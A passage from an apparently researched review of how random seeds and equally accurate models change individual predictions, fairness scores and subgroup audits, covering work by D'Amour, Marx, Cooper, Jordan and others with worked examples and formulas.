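*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reports how often the 50 copies of ResNet-50 described earlier disagreed. Their accuracy on ImageNet had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, but two copies gave different labels to 16.0% of the photographs on average. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings, they disagreed on 50.9%. ObjectNet covers only 113 of ImageNet's categories, and the copies disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet photographs from those categories, so the change of setting roughly doubled the disagreement. The models were right on only 25.9% of ObjectNet, so many of these disagreements may be between two wrong labels.

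D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier with 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet. Pairs of copies disagreed on 6.4% of ImageNet images and 25.3% of ObjectNet images. All 30 copies started from the same pretrained weights, which may partly explain the lower disagreement rate.

### Counting the people affected

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use the term predictive multiplicity for the existence of equally accurate models that give the same individual different predictions. They start from a baseline model h₀, the one a developer would normally use, and consider the set S of all models whose error rate is at most ε higher. They allow this tolerance because a model that is slightly worse on the training data may turn out better in use. They then define two measures over n people:

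$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in S}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{h\in S}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)]$$

Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer switched to a single competitor. An example from Marx and colleagues shows how much the two can differ. It has four groups of 25 people and four linear models that no other linear model can outperform on these data.

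| Group | Correct answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Suppose 100 people are divided into four groups of 25, and each of four models is wrong about everyone in a different group and right about everyone else. All four models are then 75% accurate. Switching from any one to another changes 50 of the 100 predictions, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100%, because every person would get a different prediction from at least one of the other models.

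The discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε, so the limit is lower when the baseline is more accurate. The bank's two models reach this limit.

Marx and colleagues applied the measures to eight data sets on whether people accused or convicted of crimes in the United States were later rearrested or failed to appear in court. They used integer programming, an exhaustive search that can find the competing model furthest from the baseline. One data set came from a study of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The best linear model misclassified 32.7% of the people in its training data. Among models at most one percentage point worse, the discrepancy was 17% and the ambiguity 44%. Across the eight data sets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

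These figures are worst cases, since a person counts as ambiguous even if her prediction changes only under a model that developers would be unlikely to produce. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 models on the COMPAS data with a standard method, varying only the penalties on large weights, ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy 7%. These smaller figures are probably closer to what would change in practice, while the worst-case figures show how many predictions the data leave open.

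The burden can also fall unevenly across racial groups. For predictions of violent rearrest, ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the measures to models that output probabilities. Its figures for rearrest were 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. It also found that the measures change considerably with the performance metric used to decide which models count as competitors.

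Adding a second criterion can still leave many models to choose from. Marx and colleagues added one on the COMPAS data by looking for the smallest gap in accuracy between African Americans and everyone else, and 102 models were still within 1% of the best value. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites similar evidence for deep networks and a mathematical argument that multiplicity is inevitable when data are finite.

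### How often two models agree about one person

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure arbitrariness person by person. Their self-consistency is the probability that two models from the same pipeline, trained on different samples of the data, agree about that person. To estimate it, they typically drew 101 training sets with replacement from the available examples, trained a model on each, and had every model classify the same test cases. If B₀ models answer no, B₁ answer yes, and B is the total, then

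$$\text{self-consistency} = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

With 101 models, a unanimous vote gives a self-consistency of 1, a vote of 91 to 10 gives 0.82, and a vote of 51 to 50 gives 0.495. The models are trained on different data, so low self-consistency reflects more than the random seed. The formula does not use the correct answer, so 101 models that all make the same mistake about someone are perfectly self-consistent.

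On the COMPAS data, with models built from many decision trees, about half of the test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that at least 19 of the 101 models differed from the majority prediction. Nearly a quarter of the cases had a self-consistency of about 0.5, so picking one model to decide them amounted to tossing a coin. On Old Adult, a data set for predicting income from US census records, self-consistency was above 0.9 for most people, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

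To study arbitrariness, Cooper and colleagues trained several million models on common fairness benchmarks and on mortgage records from New York and Texas, the larger of which had 576,978 examples. Individual models often had very different error rates for different groups. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, these gaps were close to zero on almost every task once they averaged over many models, even without any method designed to improve fairness. They conclude that variance makes earlier findings of unfairness on these benchmarks unreliable, because most studies tested only a few models.

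Studies usually report the size of a gap between groups and ignore its direction. If a pipeline favours neither group on average, but the gap varies between models with a standard deviation of 3 points, the gap in a single model will average 2.4 points in size. A researcher who tested only one model could mistake that gap for a bias in the pipeline.

The argument does not explain every gap. On Old Adult, false negative rates still averaged 11.6% for men and 5.3% for women. Variance between models also probably doesn't explain Buolamwini and Gebru's results, since all three programs did worst on the same group. A customer who uses one model is affected by that model's gap, even if another training run would have reversed it. Cooper and colleagues object to inferring reliable gaps from a few models, not to the claim that such gaps matter.

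### Fairness scores that change with the run

Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) tested whether retraining on the same data could change a fairness score in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* They retrained image classifiers 16 times for each of 27 techniques, 22 of them designed to reduce bias, and scored every model on seven measures. They also fixed the seed, so the runs differed only in how the software carried out the computation. The scores still varied widely, as Summers and Dinneen's experiments would suggest. In the most extreme case, the gap between two groups in their share of positive predictions ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%.

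That case was the largest of 189 combinations of technique and measure, and its standard deviation was 2.9 points. For one ordinary classifier, the same measure varied by less than 0.1 points. But even a small change can matter near a legal threshold. Two runs of one pipeline produced models with bias scores of 17.9% and 20.4%, on either side of a 20% limit used in a US legal case.

Variation between training runs can also make a harmful technique look helpful. In one pair of runs, a debiasing method scored 6.1% for bias and ordinary training scored 7.8%. Over all 16 runs, however, the method averaged 8.7% and ordinary training 7.4%. Qian and colleagues found that such a reversal was possible in 14 of 154 comparisons. Of the 32 fairness papers they surveyed, only about a third used more than one run.

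Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, investigated why fairness varies between training runs. They trained small networks to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and recorded a fairness score after every pass through the data. When 50 runs shared the same data order but had different initial weights, their scores rose and fell almost together, with an average correlation of 0.94. When runs shared initial weights but not data order, the average correlation was 0.04. Summers and Dinneen had found that the two sources mattered about equally, but they measured accuracy on a deeper network, which may explain the difference.

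The last few batches of training seem to have most of the influence on a model's fairness scores. When Ganesh and colleagues gave differently trained models the same final sequence of batches, the models' fairness scores converged. High-earning women, the rarest group in the data, were almost twice as likely as any other group to have their prediction change at least once during late training. A measure that compares groups will therefore vary a lot even if overall performance is steady.

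The scores from successive passes of one run also had nearly the same distribution as the final scores of 200 separate runs. Ganesh and colleagues suggest estimating the spread from these passes, which took a fiftieth of the computation in their comparison. The estimate may be less reliable for networks much larger than theirs, which had one intermediate layer.

D'Amour and colleagues checked how much of the variation in accuracy across ten models that classify skin conditions was sampling noise. They compared the variation within each of four skin types with the variation in random groups of the same size. Only type IV, with 798 test images, varied clearly more than chance would suggest (p = 0.03). Chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time in four independent tests, so the evidence for a real effect of the seed is weak.

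Language models show similar variation. Ganesh and colleagues describe a study by Soares and colleagues in which changing the seed greatly altered the fairness of large language models, with no clear trend by model size. They also describe work by Sellam and colleagues, who trained BERT from scratch 25 times and found enough variation to question the value of common debiasing methods.

### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone

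The moral complaint is clearest for an applicant whom one of the bank's two equally accurate models approves and the other refuses. If the bank refuses her, it cannot justify the decision by saying that it chose the more accurate model. It may tell her that her income was too low, although the other model would have approved her with the same income. Marx and colleagues argue that people in this position should have a say in the choice of model and be able to contest their predictions. Cooper and colleagues add that arbitrary predictions cast doubt on the legitimacy of automated decisions and raise questions of due process.

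*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2021) argues that arbitrariness is not a moral concern in itself. It points out that an algorithm can replace thousands of people who each used their own criteria, some of them also arbitrary. It holds that an isolated arbitrary decision need not wrong the person it misclassifies. It makes an exception when many institutions rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms built from the same data, because one error can then shut a person out of many opportunities.

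The loan example gives their position some support. If both models misjudged the same 100 applicants, the choice of model would not affect anyone's result, but those 100 people would be certain to get the wrong one. In the example, the models misjudge different applicants, so if the bank picks a model at random, 200 people each have an even chance of a wrong result. The expected number of errors is 100 either way, so making the models agree would remove the arbitrariness without improving accuracy, and it would concentrate the errors on fewer people.

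But a random seed differs from an open lottery because lottery applicants know that chance decided, while a refused borrower is likely to think the bank has judged her a bad risk. The arbitrariness may also affect some groups more than others. In the data on violent rearrest, predictions depended on the choice of model for nearly three quarters of one group, compared with just over a third of another. Creel and Hellman's point about isolated decisions does not address this inequality.

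### Using the freedom to choose

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, point out that when several models are equally accurate, a developer can choose among them by another criterion, such as a smaller difference between groups, without losing accuracy. They recognise that this freedom makes the final choice harder to justify to a person whom another model would have treated better.

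Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies using algorithms in housing, employment and credit should be legally required to search for a less discriminatory model and use it. If such a model is just as accurate, a company can hardly cite accuracy as its reason for using a more discriminatory one. US law already allows claims against practices that harm one group disproportionately, and a company defending its model would have to show that it had made a reasonable search. New regulations could also require companies to search while they are building the model.

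The results on retraining make such a search harder. The company should check its choice on fresh data, as with any model picked as the best of many, and repeat the search whenever it retrains. Even if the search succeeds, individual decisions remain arbitrary if many models meet both criteria, as 102 did on the COMPAS data.

A company could also use the same freedom to pass an audit. Ganesh and colleagues made trained models much fairer by training them for one more pass over the same data, reordered so that the last batches contained equal numbers of high- and low-earning women. A different order made the models less fair while largely preserving overall accuracy. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of the field, covers both uses, with categories for responsible AI and hacking metrics.

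### Voting and abstaining

The most direct remedy is to train many models and use the majority decision. Suppose each model has the same independent chance of approving a particular applicant. The table compares her chance of being refused by one model and by a majority of 101 models.

| Chance that one model approves her | Refusal by one model | Refusal by the majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
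| 52% | 48% | 34% |
| 60% | 40% | 2% |
| 75% | 25% | below 0.1% |

Taking a majority vote among models nearly removes chance from the decision for an applicant whom 60% of them would approve, but it doesn't reduce chance at all when the models split evenly. Voting also makes some errors more likely. A creditworthy applicant whom only 40% of models would approve has a 40% chance of approval with one model and a 2% chance with the vote.

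The other drawback is that the developer has to train 101 models and run all of them on every case. This takes little computation for small models like those Cooper and colleagues used, but a lot for large networks. Banerjee and colleagues propose a way to decide how many runs are enough. They average the output scores of a group of models and compare the distribution of those averages with a reference distribution built from many separate runs. Their measure is based on the share of test cases one would have to discount before a statistical test no longer detected a difference between the two distributions.

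When the models disagree about a person, the system can abstain and pass the case to a human reviewer. If the bank abstains whenever its two models disagree, it has to review 200 applications by hand, but the other 800 decisions are all correct. Either model alone would have got 100 of those 200 right, so the bank gives up one correct automatic decision for each error it avoids.

Cooper and colleagues tested a vote among 101 models that abstains unless at least 87 agree, which corresponds to a minimum self-consistency of 0.75. On Old Adult, the error rate was 17% for single models, 8% for the people the vote classified, and close to 40% for those on whom it abstained. By these figures, the vote abstained on roughly a quarter of the total. On COMPAS, it would have abstained on almost half of the test cases.

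In another version, each of the 101 voters was itself the majority vote of several models. This double vote abstained less often, but its error rate on Old Adult was 14%. The table shows error rates for two groups on three data sets. The figures for both voting methods cover only people for whom the system gave an answer.

| Data set, error and groups | Single model | Vote with abstention | Double vote with abstention |
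|---|---|---|---|
| Old Adult, false negatives, women / men | 5.3% / 11.6% | 3.5% / 7.6% | 4.9% / 10.7% |
| New York mortgages, false negatives, Hispanic / other | 10.1% / 9.4% | 3.3% / 2.2% | 8.0% / 5.8% |
| COMPAS, false positives, non-white / white | 14.7% / 12.6% | 11.4% / 8.4% | 12.9% / 11.1% |

Both methods lowered the error rate for every group but did not always narrow the gap between groups. With the simple vote, the gap shrank from 6.3 to 4.1 points on Old Adult, but grew from 0.7 to 1.1 points on the mortgage data and from 2.1 to 3.0 points on COMPAS. So abstention can make decisions more accurate and less arbitrary without making error rates more equal across groups.

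Abstention can also be unequal. On Old Adult, the simple vote abstained more often for men, so more men would have had to wait for another decision. Cooper and colleagues consider this better than giving one group more arbitrary predictions, and they found such differences uncommon. Whether it is better depends on how the abstained cases are then decided. A loan officer who asks for more documents may do well on cases where the models are wrong 40% of the time, but a hurried officer who sees only the same data may be as arbitrary as the models.

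Marx and colleagues want developers to report ambiguity and discrepancy alongside test error, so that the people affected can take part in the choice. They don't recommend a single remedy for every case, but the options they mention include not using the model and giving a favourable result to everyone with conflicting predictions. Under the second option, the bank in the loan example would lend to every creditworthy applicant among the 200, but also to those who would not repay.

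## How much of the measured spread is real

All four views start from measured differences between training runs or between subgroups. Some of those differences would disappear on a larger test set. If one model is right on 9,450 of 10,000 photographs and another on 9,430, the first may be better, or the test set may happen to contain a few more photographs that suit it.

Telling these explanations apart requires distinguishing two kinds of variance. Test-set variance, which researchers usually report, is the variance in accuracy between training runs on one finite test set. Distribution-wise variance is the variance in accuracy between runs on the whole population from which the test set is drawn. Only distribution-wise variance means that some runs produce better models than others. Researchers have to estimate it because they never see the whole population.

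### Lucky seeds on new photographs

Jordan (2023) argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions* that ordinary training produces almost no distribution-wise variance, meaning that runs barely differ in their accuracy on the distribution from which the test set is drawn. He trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 and 64 passes through the data, with 60,000 runs at each length that differed only in the seed. After 64 passes, test-set accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. Some runs exceeded 95%, with over 10% fewer errors than average.

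To test whether the lucky seeds had produced better models, Jordan split the 10,000 test photographs in half. The network with the highest score on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second. A developer who retrained many times and kept the best model would therefore gain almost nothing on new photographs. Picard's extreme seeds may have been lucky in the same way, but most of his runs were short, and when Jordan trained networks for only 4 passes, those that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other.

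### Subtracting the noise

Jordan attributes the result to what he calls independent errors, meaning that getting one test example wrong doesn't change a run's chance of getting another wrong. Of the networks trained for 64 passes, 36.2% classified one difficult photograph correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of the networks (0.362 × 0.607) should have been right on both, and 21.83% were. Among the roughly 50 million pairs of test photographs, only five deviated from independence by more than 2 percentage points.

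The test score then behaves like the average of 10,000 coin flips, each with its own bias. Let eᵢ be 1 if a run gets example i wrong and 0 otherwise, and let εᵢ be the share of runs that get it wrong. The formula that Zhou and colleagues applied to stress tests then gives the variance of the error rate on a test set S with n examples:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(e_i, e_j)$$

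Independent errors would leave only the first sum. The second is positive if some runs produce better models than others.

The distribution-wise variance V equals the average covariance between two examples drawn at random from the population. The second sum contains n(n − 1) such covariances, so on average over test sets it contributes V(n − 1)/n. Solving for V gives an estimator that is correct on average:

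$$\hat{V} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left[\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right]$$

After 64 passes, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, and independent errors would have produced 0.145. The factor n/(n − 1) is negligible with 10,000 examples, so the real standard deviation is about √(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.03 points, or 3 photographs in 10,000. After 4 passes, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points, and independent errors would have produced 0.22. That leaves √(0.56² − 0.22²) ≈ 0.52 points, so most of the spread after short training is real.

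In Reveron-Fonseca's variance formula, V is the seed term and independent errors make up the seed-by-item term. If the seed term is close to zero, testing one run on more data works about as well as training more runs. Testing on 100,000 photographs instead of 10,000 would reduce the contribution of independent errors from 0.145 to 0.046 points. This weakens the case for repeated training, but the warning about small gains still holds because a lead of 0.1 points between two single runs on the usual test set is well within the noise, whatever the source of that noise.

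Few researchers could repeat the measurement, because it depends on the difference between two nearly equal numbers. Detecting a real standard deviation of 0.03 points on this test set with 80% probability would take roughly 4,000 runs. With ten runs, the estimate of V will often be negative. Large spreads can be checked with fewer runs, because independent errors can never produce a standard deviation above √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the average accuracy. Anything beyond that limit must be real, while a spread below it could be real, noise or a mixture.

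### Why equally good models get different scores

Jordan traces the amount of variation in the scores of equally good models to a property called class-wise calibration, which *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) introduced. Suppose many runs of a training pipeline classify the same photographs. The pipeline is class-wise calibrated if, among the photographs that about 35% of the runs label "cat", about 35% really show cats, and if the same holds for every other percentage and category.

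With only two categories, this property fixes the amount of noise. Take the examples that a share q of the runs label positive. By calibration, a share q of these examples really are positive, and a share 1 − q of the runs get them wrong. The other examples are negative, and a share q of the runs get those wrong. The average error rate on the whole collection is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). On each single example, the variance between runs is q(1 − q), which is exactly half of that. If V is negligible, averaging over all n examples gives

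$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S) \approx \frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}$$

With a 10% error rate and 1,000 test examples, the variance across training runs is 0.1/2,000, which gives a standard deviation of 0.71 points. The usual binomial assumption gives a variance of 0.1 × 0.9/1,000 and a standard deviation of 0.95 points. The binomial figure is larger because it treats every example as equally hard, whereas in practice most runs get the easy examples right, so those examples add little variance. A researcher who retrains and uses the same test set should expect a standard deviation of 0.71 points, while 0.95 points is the standard error for a claim about new examples.

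Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-way tasks, made by splitting the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups in every possible way. The formula explained 99.6% of the variation in the observed standard deviations. For tasks with k categories, he proved only that the variance is at least the error rate divided by nk. For his 64-pass networks, this implies a standard deviation of at least 0.07 points, about half of what he observed.

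A calibrated pipeline can't avoid this noise, or disagreement between runs, unless it stops making errors. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* proves that under class-wise calibration, the disagreement rate between two runs equals their error rate on average. When Jordan trained pairs of networks with different seeds for 128 passes, the paired networks disagreed on 5.19% of the test photographs. His result therefore does not refute the objection that a random seed decides individual cases, because seeds that are equally good on average may still give different people the wrong answer.

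Kirsch and Gal (2022) found in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that calibration gets worse as the models disagree more, even on ordinary data. Checking whether calibration holds on a new data set also requires labels, and with labels one could measure the error directly. The formula is therefore risky for unfamiliar data. The estimator for V doesn't have this problem, because its derivation doesn't use calibration.

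With two categories, a developer can estimate the noise from two runs, without labels or an assumption of calibration. If a run classifies an example correctly with probability q, two runs disagree on it with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the variance between runs. If two models disagree on 10% of 1,000 cases and errors are independent across cases, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs is √(0.1/2,000), or 0.71 percentage points.

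### Where training runs really differ

Jordan found two exceptions to his conclusion, one of which is unstable training. He fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a set of sentence pairs, some of which are paraphrases. The table compares these runs with his other experiments, and the last column shows the real variance as a share of the observed variance.

| Training | Runs | Observed standard deviation | Estimated real standard deviation | Real share of variance |
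|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 60,000 | 0.56 points | 0.52 points | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 60,000 | 0.149 points | 0.033 points | 5% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.118 points | 0.034 points | 8% |
| BERT-base on MRPC | 1,000 | 0.80 points | 0.21 points | 7% |
| BERT-large on MRPC | 1,000 | 2.24 points | 2.08 points | 86% |

The observed standard deviation of BERT-large is almost three times that of BERT-base, but its real standard deviation is ten times that of BERT-base. This difference affects how well the common strategy of fine-tuning many times and keeping the model that does best on a validation set works. The strategy can work for BERT-large, but for BERT-base, the top 15% of runs on the validation set beat the average on the test set by only 0.09 points.

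The real spread can also rise sharply when the observed spread rises only slightly. When Jordan doubled the step size from its best value in his CIFAR-10 training, the observed standard deviation rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, while the estimated distribution-wise variance grew fivefold. He conjectures that the best step size is generally the largest one that adds no significant distribution-wise variance.

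Other experiments show real differences even without the estimator. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three training seeds produced language models that scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Independent errors on a test this size would produce a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points, so nearly all of the spread is real, though three runs give only a rough estimate of its size. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, run-to-run variation was about twice the sampling error, so at least half of the variance must be real.

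Le and Cao compare their split of the test images with Jordan's. The correlation between Jordan's two halves was only 3.1%, so the strong correlation for Le and Cao's digit networks points to real differences in certified robustness. The weaker correlation for the Mars images suggests a mixture of real differences and noise.

The other exception is distribution shift. Jordan tested his 1,000 ImageNet networks on four more sets of images and estimated the real standard deviation for each set.

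| Test set | Relation to the training data | Real standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | same source | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | new sample, meant to match | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | shifted | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R | shifted | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | shifted | 0.257 points |

Accuracy on sketches has a standard deviation of 0.257 points across runs, so the best and worst of 50 runs will differ by more than a point on average, even though all 50 are practically equal on the original distribution.

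### How far Jordan and D'Amour agree

Jordan's main conclusion is compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' claim that runs with equal test scores can be very different models, because the two claims concern different data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* even contains a smaller version of Jordan's result. D'Amour and colleagues compared the spread in accuracy between their ImageNet models with the spread expected if the errors fell at random across the models. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the observed spread was consistent with chance, with p = 0.20 for the ResNet-50 models and 0.47 for the larger BiT models. On ObjectNet it was clearly too large for chance, with p = 0.002 and p < 0.001. The size of the effect is also similar to Jordan's, since the ResNet-50 models' accuracy on ObjectNet had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points.

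So they agree that seeds barely affect average accuracy on familiar data but can matter on unfamiliar data. Jordan writes that the reason is unknown, but he sees support for a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. They analysed logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and found that a model's behaviour depends more on its starting weights when test data lie outside the range of the training data. The two-weight disease model described earlier works the same way, because training never changes the difference between its weights.

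Runs with nearly equal accuracy over a whole population can still have real differences in accuracy on subgroups. One run may be better for one group and worse for another, and these differences can cancel in the average. Jordan's check on pairs of photographs isn't precise enough to exclude this. If every pair of examples in a subgroup had a covariance of 0.0004, far below his threshold of 0.02, accuracy on that subgroup would have a real standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

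A larger spread within a subgroup doesn't prove that the runs really differ there. If a group makes up a ninth of the test set and is as hard as the rest, the standard deviation from noise alone is three times as large for the group as for the whole set. Zhuang and colleagues found a factor of up to 3.3 for older people, which noise alone could explain if older people made up about one photograph in eleven.

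### Gaps between groups that are equal

Sampling noise also affects comparisons between groups. Suppose a model is 90% accurate for each of four groups, and an auditor tests 100 people from each. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 points. The highest of four normally distributed values exceeds the lowest by 2.06 standard deviations on average, so the auditor should expect a best-to-worst gap of about 6.2 points even though the true gap is zero. The gap will exceed about 11 points in one audit out of twenty. The table gives the expected gap for other numbers of groups.

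| Number of groups | 100 people per group | 1,000 per group | 10,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 points | 1.1 points | 0.3 points |
| 4 | 6.2 points | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 9.2 points | 2.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 20 | 11.2 points | 3.5 points | 1.1 points |

Training more models only partly reduces the gap between groups, because all the models are tested on the same 400 people. If this is a binary task with class-wise calibration, averaging over infinitely many runs would lower the expected gap for four groups of 100 from 6.2 to 4.1 points. The remaining gap arises because some groups happen to contain more hard cases, and only testing more people can reduce it.

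Lum and colleagues studied six ways to summarise differences between groups, including the best-to-worst gap, and found that noise inflates all of them. It also distorts comparisons between attributes. If an auditor divides the same 5,000 people into 15 age bands and then into 40 language groups, the language groups are smaller, so language will seem to matter more even if the true differences are the same. A developer who believes the inflated figure may retrain the model to close a gap that doesn't exist and lose accuracy for everyone.

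Some audits find gaps too large for sampling noise to explain. In *Gender Shades*, IBM's program misclassified 34.7% of about 270 darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. The standard error of the larger figure is about 3 points, far smaller than the 34-point gap.

### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction is to give each group's score an interval. Suppose the auditor's four groups score 94%, 91%, 89% and 84%, a gap of 10 points between the best and worst. The 95% interval runs from about 88% to 97% for the best group and from about 76% to 90% for the worst. The overlap is a reason to be cautious about the gap, but intervals can overlap slightly even when a direct test finds a clear difference between the groups.

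A direct test of the best group against the worst gives a misleading p = 0.02, because the auditor chose these two groups after seeing the results. A permutation test accounts for that choice. The auditor shuffles the group labels among the 400 people, recalculates the best-to-worst gap, and repeats this many times. More than one shuffle in ten produces a gap of at least 10 points, so the result is compatible with both equal accuracy and a real difference of several points.

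Lum and colleagues prefer to estimate how large the true differences are. They show that the observed variance between groups equals, on average, the true variance plus the groups' average sampling variance. Subtracting the sampling variance therefore gives an estimate of the true variance, much as in Jordan's analysis of training runs. In the example, the observed variance is 17.7 squared percentage points and the average sampling variance is 9.3. The difference is 8.4, which lowers the estimated standard deviation between groups from 4.2 to 2.9 points.

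Ordinary bootstrap intervals are unreliable for this estimate because the bootstrap resamples observed results that already contain noise, and resampling adds more. In simulations with 100 groups of 50 people and equal true accuracy, the 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even after subtracting the sampling variance. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice the sampling variance from the estimate in each bootstrap sample. Their intervals contained the true value in 99.7% of cases when the groups had equal accuracy and 94.9% when they differed.

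Lum and colleagues also tried the correction on Adult, a set of 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, with a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. The smallest of eight age groups made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. Without the correction, the share of high earners the model identified seemed to differ between age groups and between racial groups. With the correction, the intervals for these differences included zero. They add that a small measured difference doesn't prove that a system is fair.

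### Borrowing strength from other groups

These corrections improve the summary but leave each group with its own noisy score. Partial pooling also changes the individual scores, by moving each of them towards the mean. If z is a group's measured accuracy, d its sampling variance, σ² the true variance between groups and μ the overall mean, the new estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \gamma z + (1-\gamma)\mu, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d}$$

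A large group has a small d, so γ is close to 1 and its score barely changes, while a tiny group's score ends up near the mean. In the example, with d = 9.3 for every group and σ² = 8.4, γ is about 0.48. The worst group's score rises from 84% to 86.9% and the best group's falls from 94% to 91.6%, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 4.8.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, measured how much this helps. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's language model phi-4 on 34 types of task, using a random tenth of the 9,324 questions, or about 27 for each type. They then compared each estimate with phi-4's actual accuracy on the full set. The typical error was 8.2 points when they used each type's own sample, and pooling towards a common mean barely reduced it. Most of the improvement came from using two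 other pieces of information, how many earlier models had answered each question correctly and which benchmark each task type came from. With both, the typical error fell to 5.9 points.

Auditors can also use results from groups that share an attribute. If a sample includes only a handful of older women, the model's results on other women and other older people can help estimate how well it performs for them. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses this idea and reports reliable estimates for groups of fewer than 25 people, which evaluators often leave out or merge into "other".

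If a model really does perform worse on a small group, pooling moves that group's score towards the mean and hides a problem that an audit is supposed to protect the group from. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found in simulations of school assessments that strong pooling increased the error for very small groups that differed from the groups whose data they borrowed. A developer who reports pooled scores should therefore also publish each group's raw score and the number of people in it. A low raw score in a small group is a reason to test more of its members.

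### Ten models and four skin types

Both kinds of noise affected the test by D'Amour and colleagues, described earlier, of ten models that classify skin conditions. The models differed more within some skin types than overall, but these groups were smaller than the whole test set, so their scores would have varied more anyway.

The table shows how each skin type compares with random groups of the same size. The p-value is the share of those random groups in which the models' accuracy varied at least as much as it did for that skin type.

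| Skin type | Test images | p |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV shows spread beyond noise. D'Amour and colleagues expected type III to behave like the test set as a whole and type V to be too small for a reliable answer, which leaves two tests of interest. Even with two tests, chance would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 6% of the time. They call the results exploratory.

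The seed may still have an effect for type II, despite this result, because a test with ten runs can easily miss a small one. Suppose independent errors give a standard deviation of 1 point within a skin type, and real differences between runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The observed standard deviation would then be 1.12 points on average, and a test at the 5% level with ten runs would detect the excess over 1 point only about 14% of the time.

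More images would settle such cases faster than more training runs. In this example, detecting the real differences with 80% probability would take about 240 runs with the original images. With four times as many images of that skin type, the noise would fall to 0.5 points and about 26 runs would be enough. The developer should name the skin type in advance rather than pick the one with the lowest p-value. New images would also allow Jordan's check. If the models that did best on the old images of type IV also do best on the new ones, the differences are real.

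The new images also need to be a random sample of the patients in question. Kawano and colleagues demonstrate the problem with non-random samples using PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users rated a language model's answers. They sampled rejected answers at about twice the rate of the others, then estimated average satisfaction as if the sample were random. The error remained as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have. A clinic that mainly collects images doctors have complained about would have the same problem, and collecting more of them would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

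## Whether stability on familiar data carries over to new conditions

Developers usually have plenty of labelled data from the conditions they trained on, but little or none from the places where customers will use the model. They would therefore like to use good, steady results on familiar data to predict results elsewhere. Some researchers hold that accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy under distribution shift, so a developer can pick the model that scores best on familiar data. Others, including D'Amour and colleagues, reply that this score cannot help a developer choose between models that have the same score.

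### Accuracy on the line

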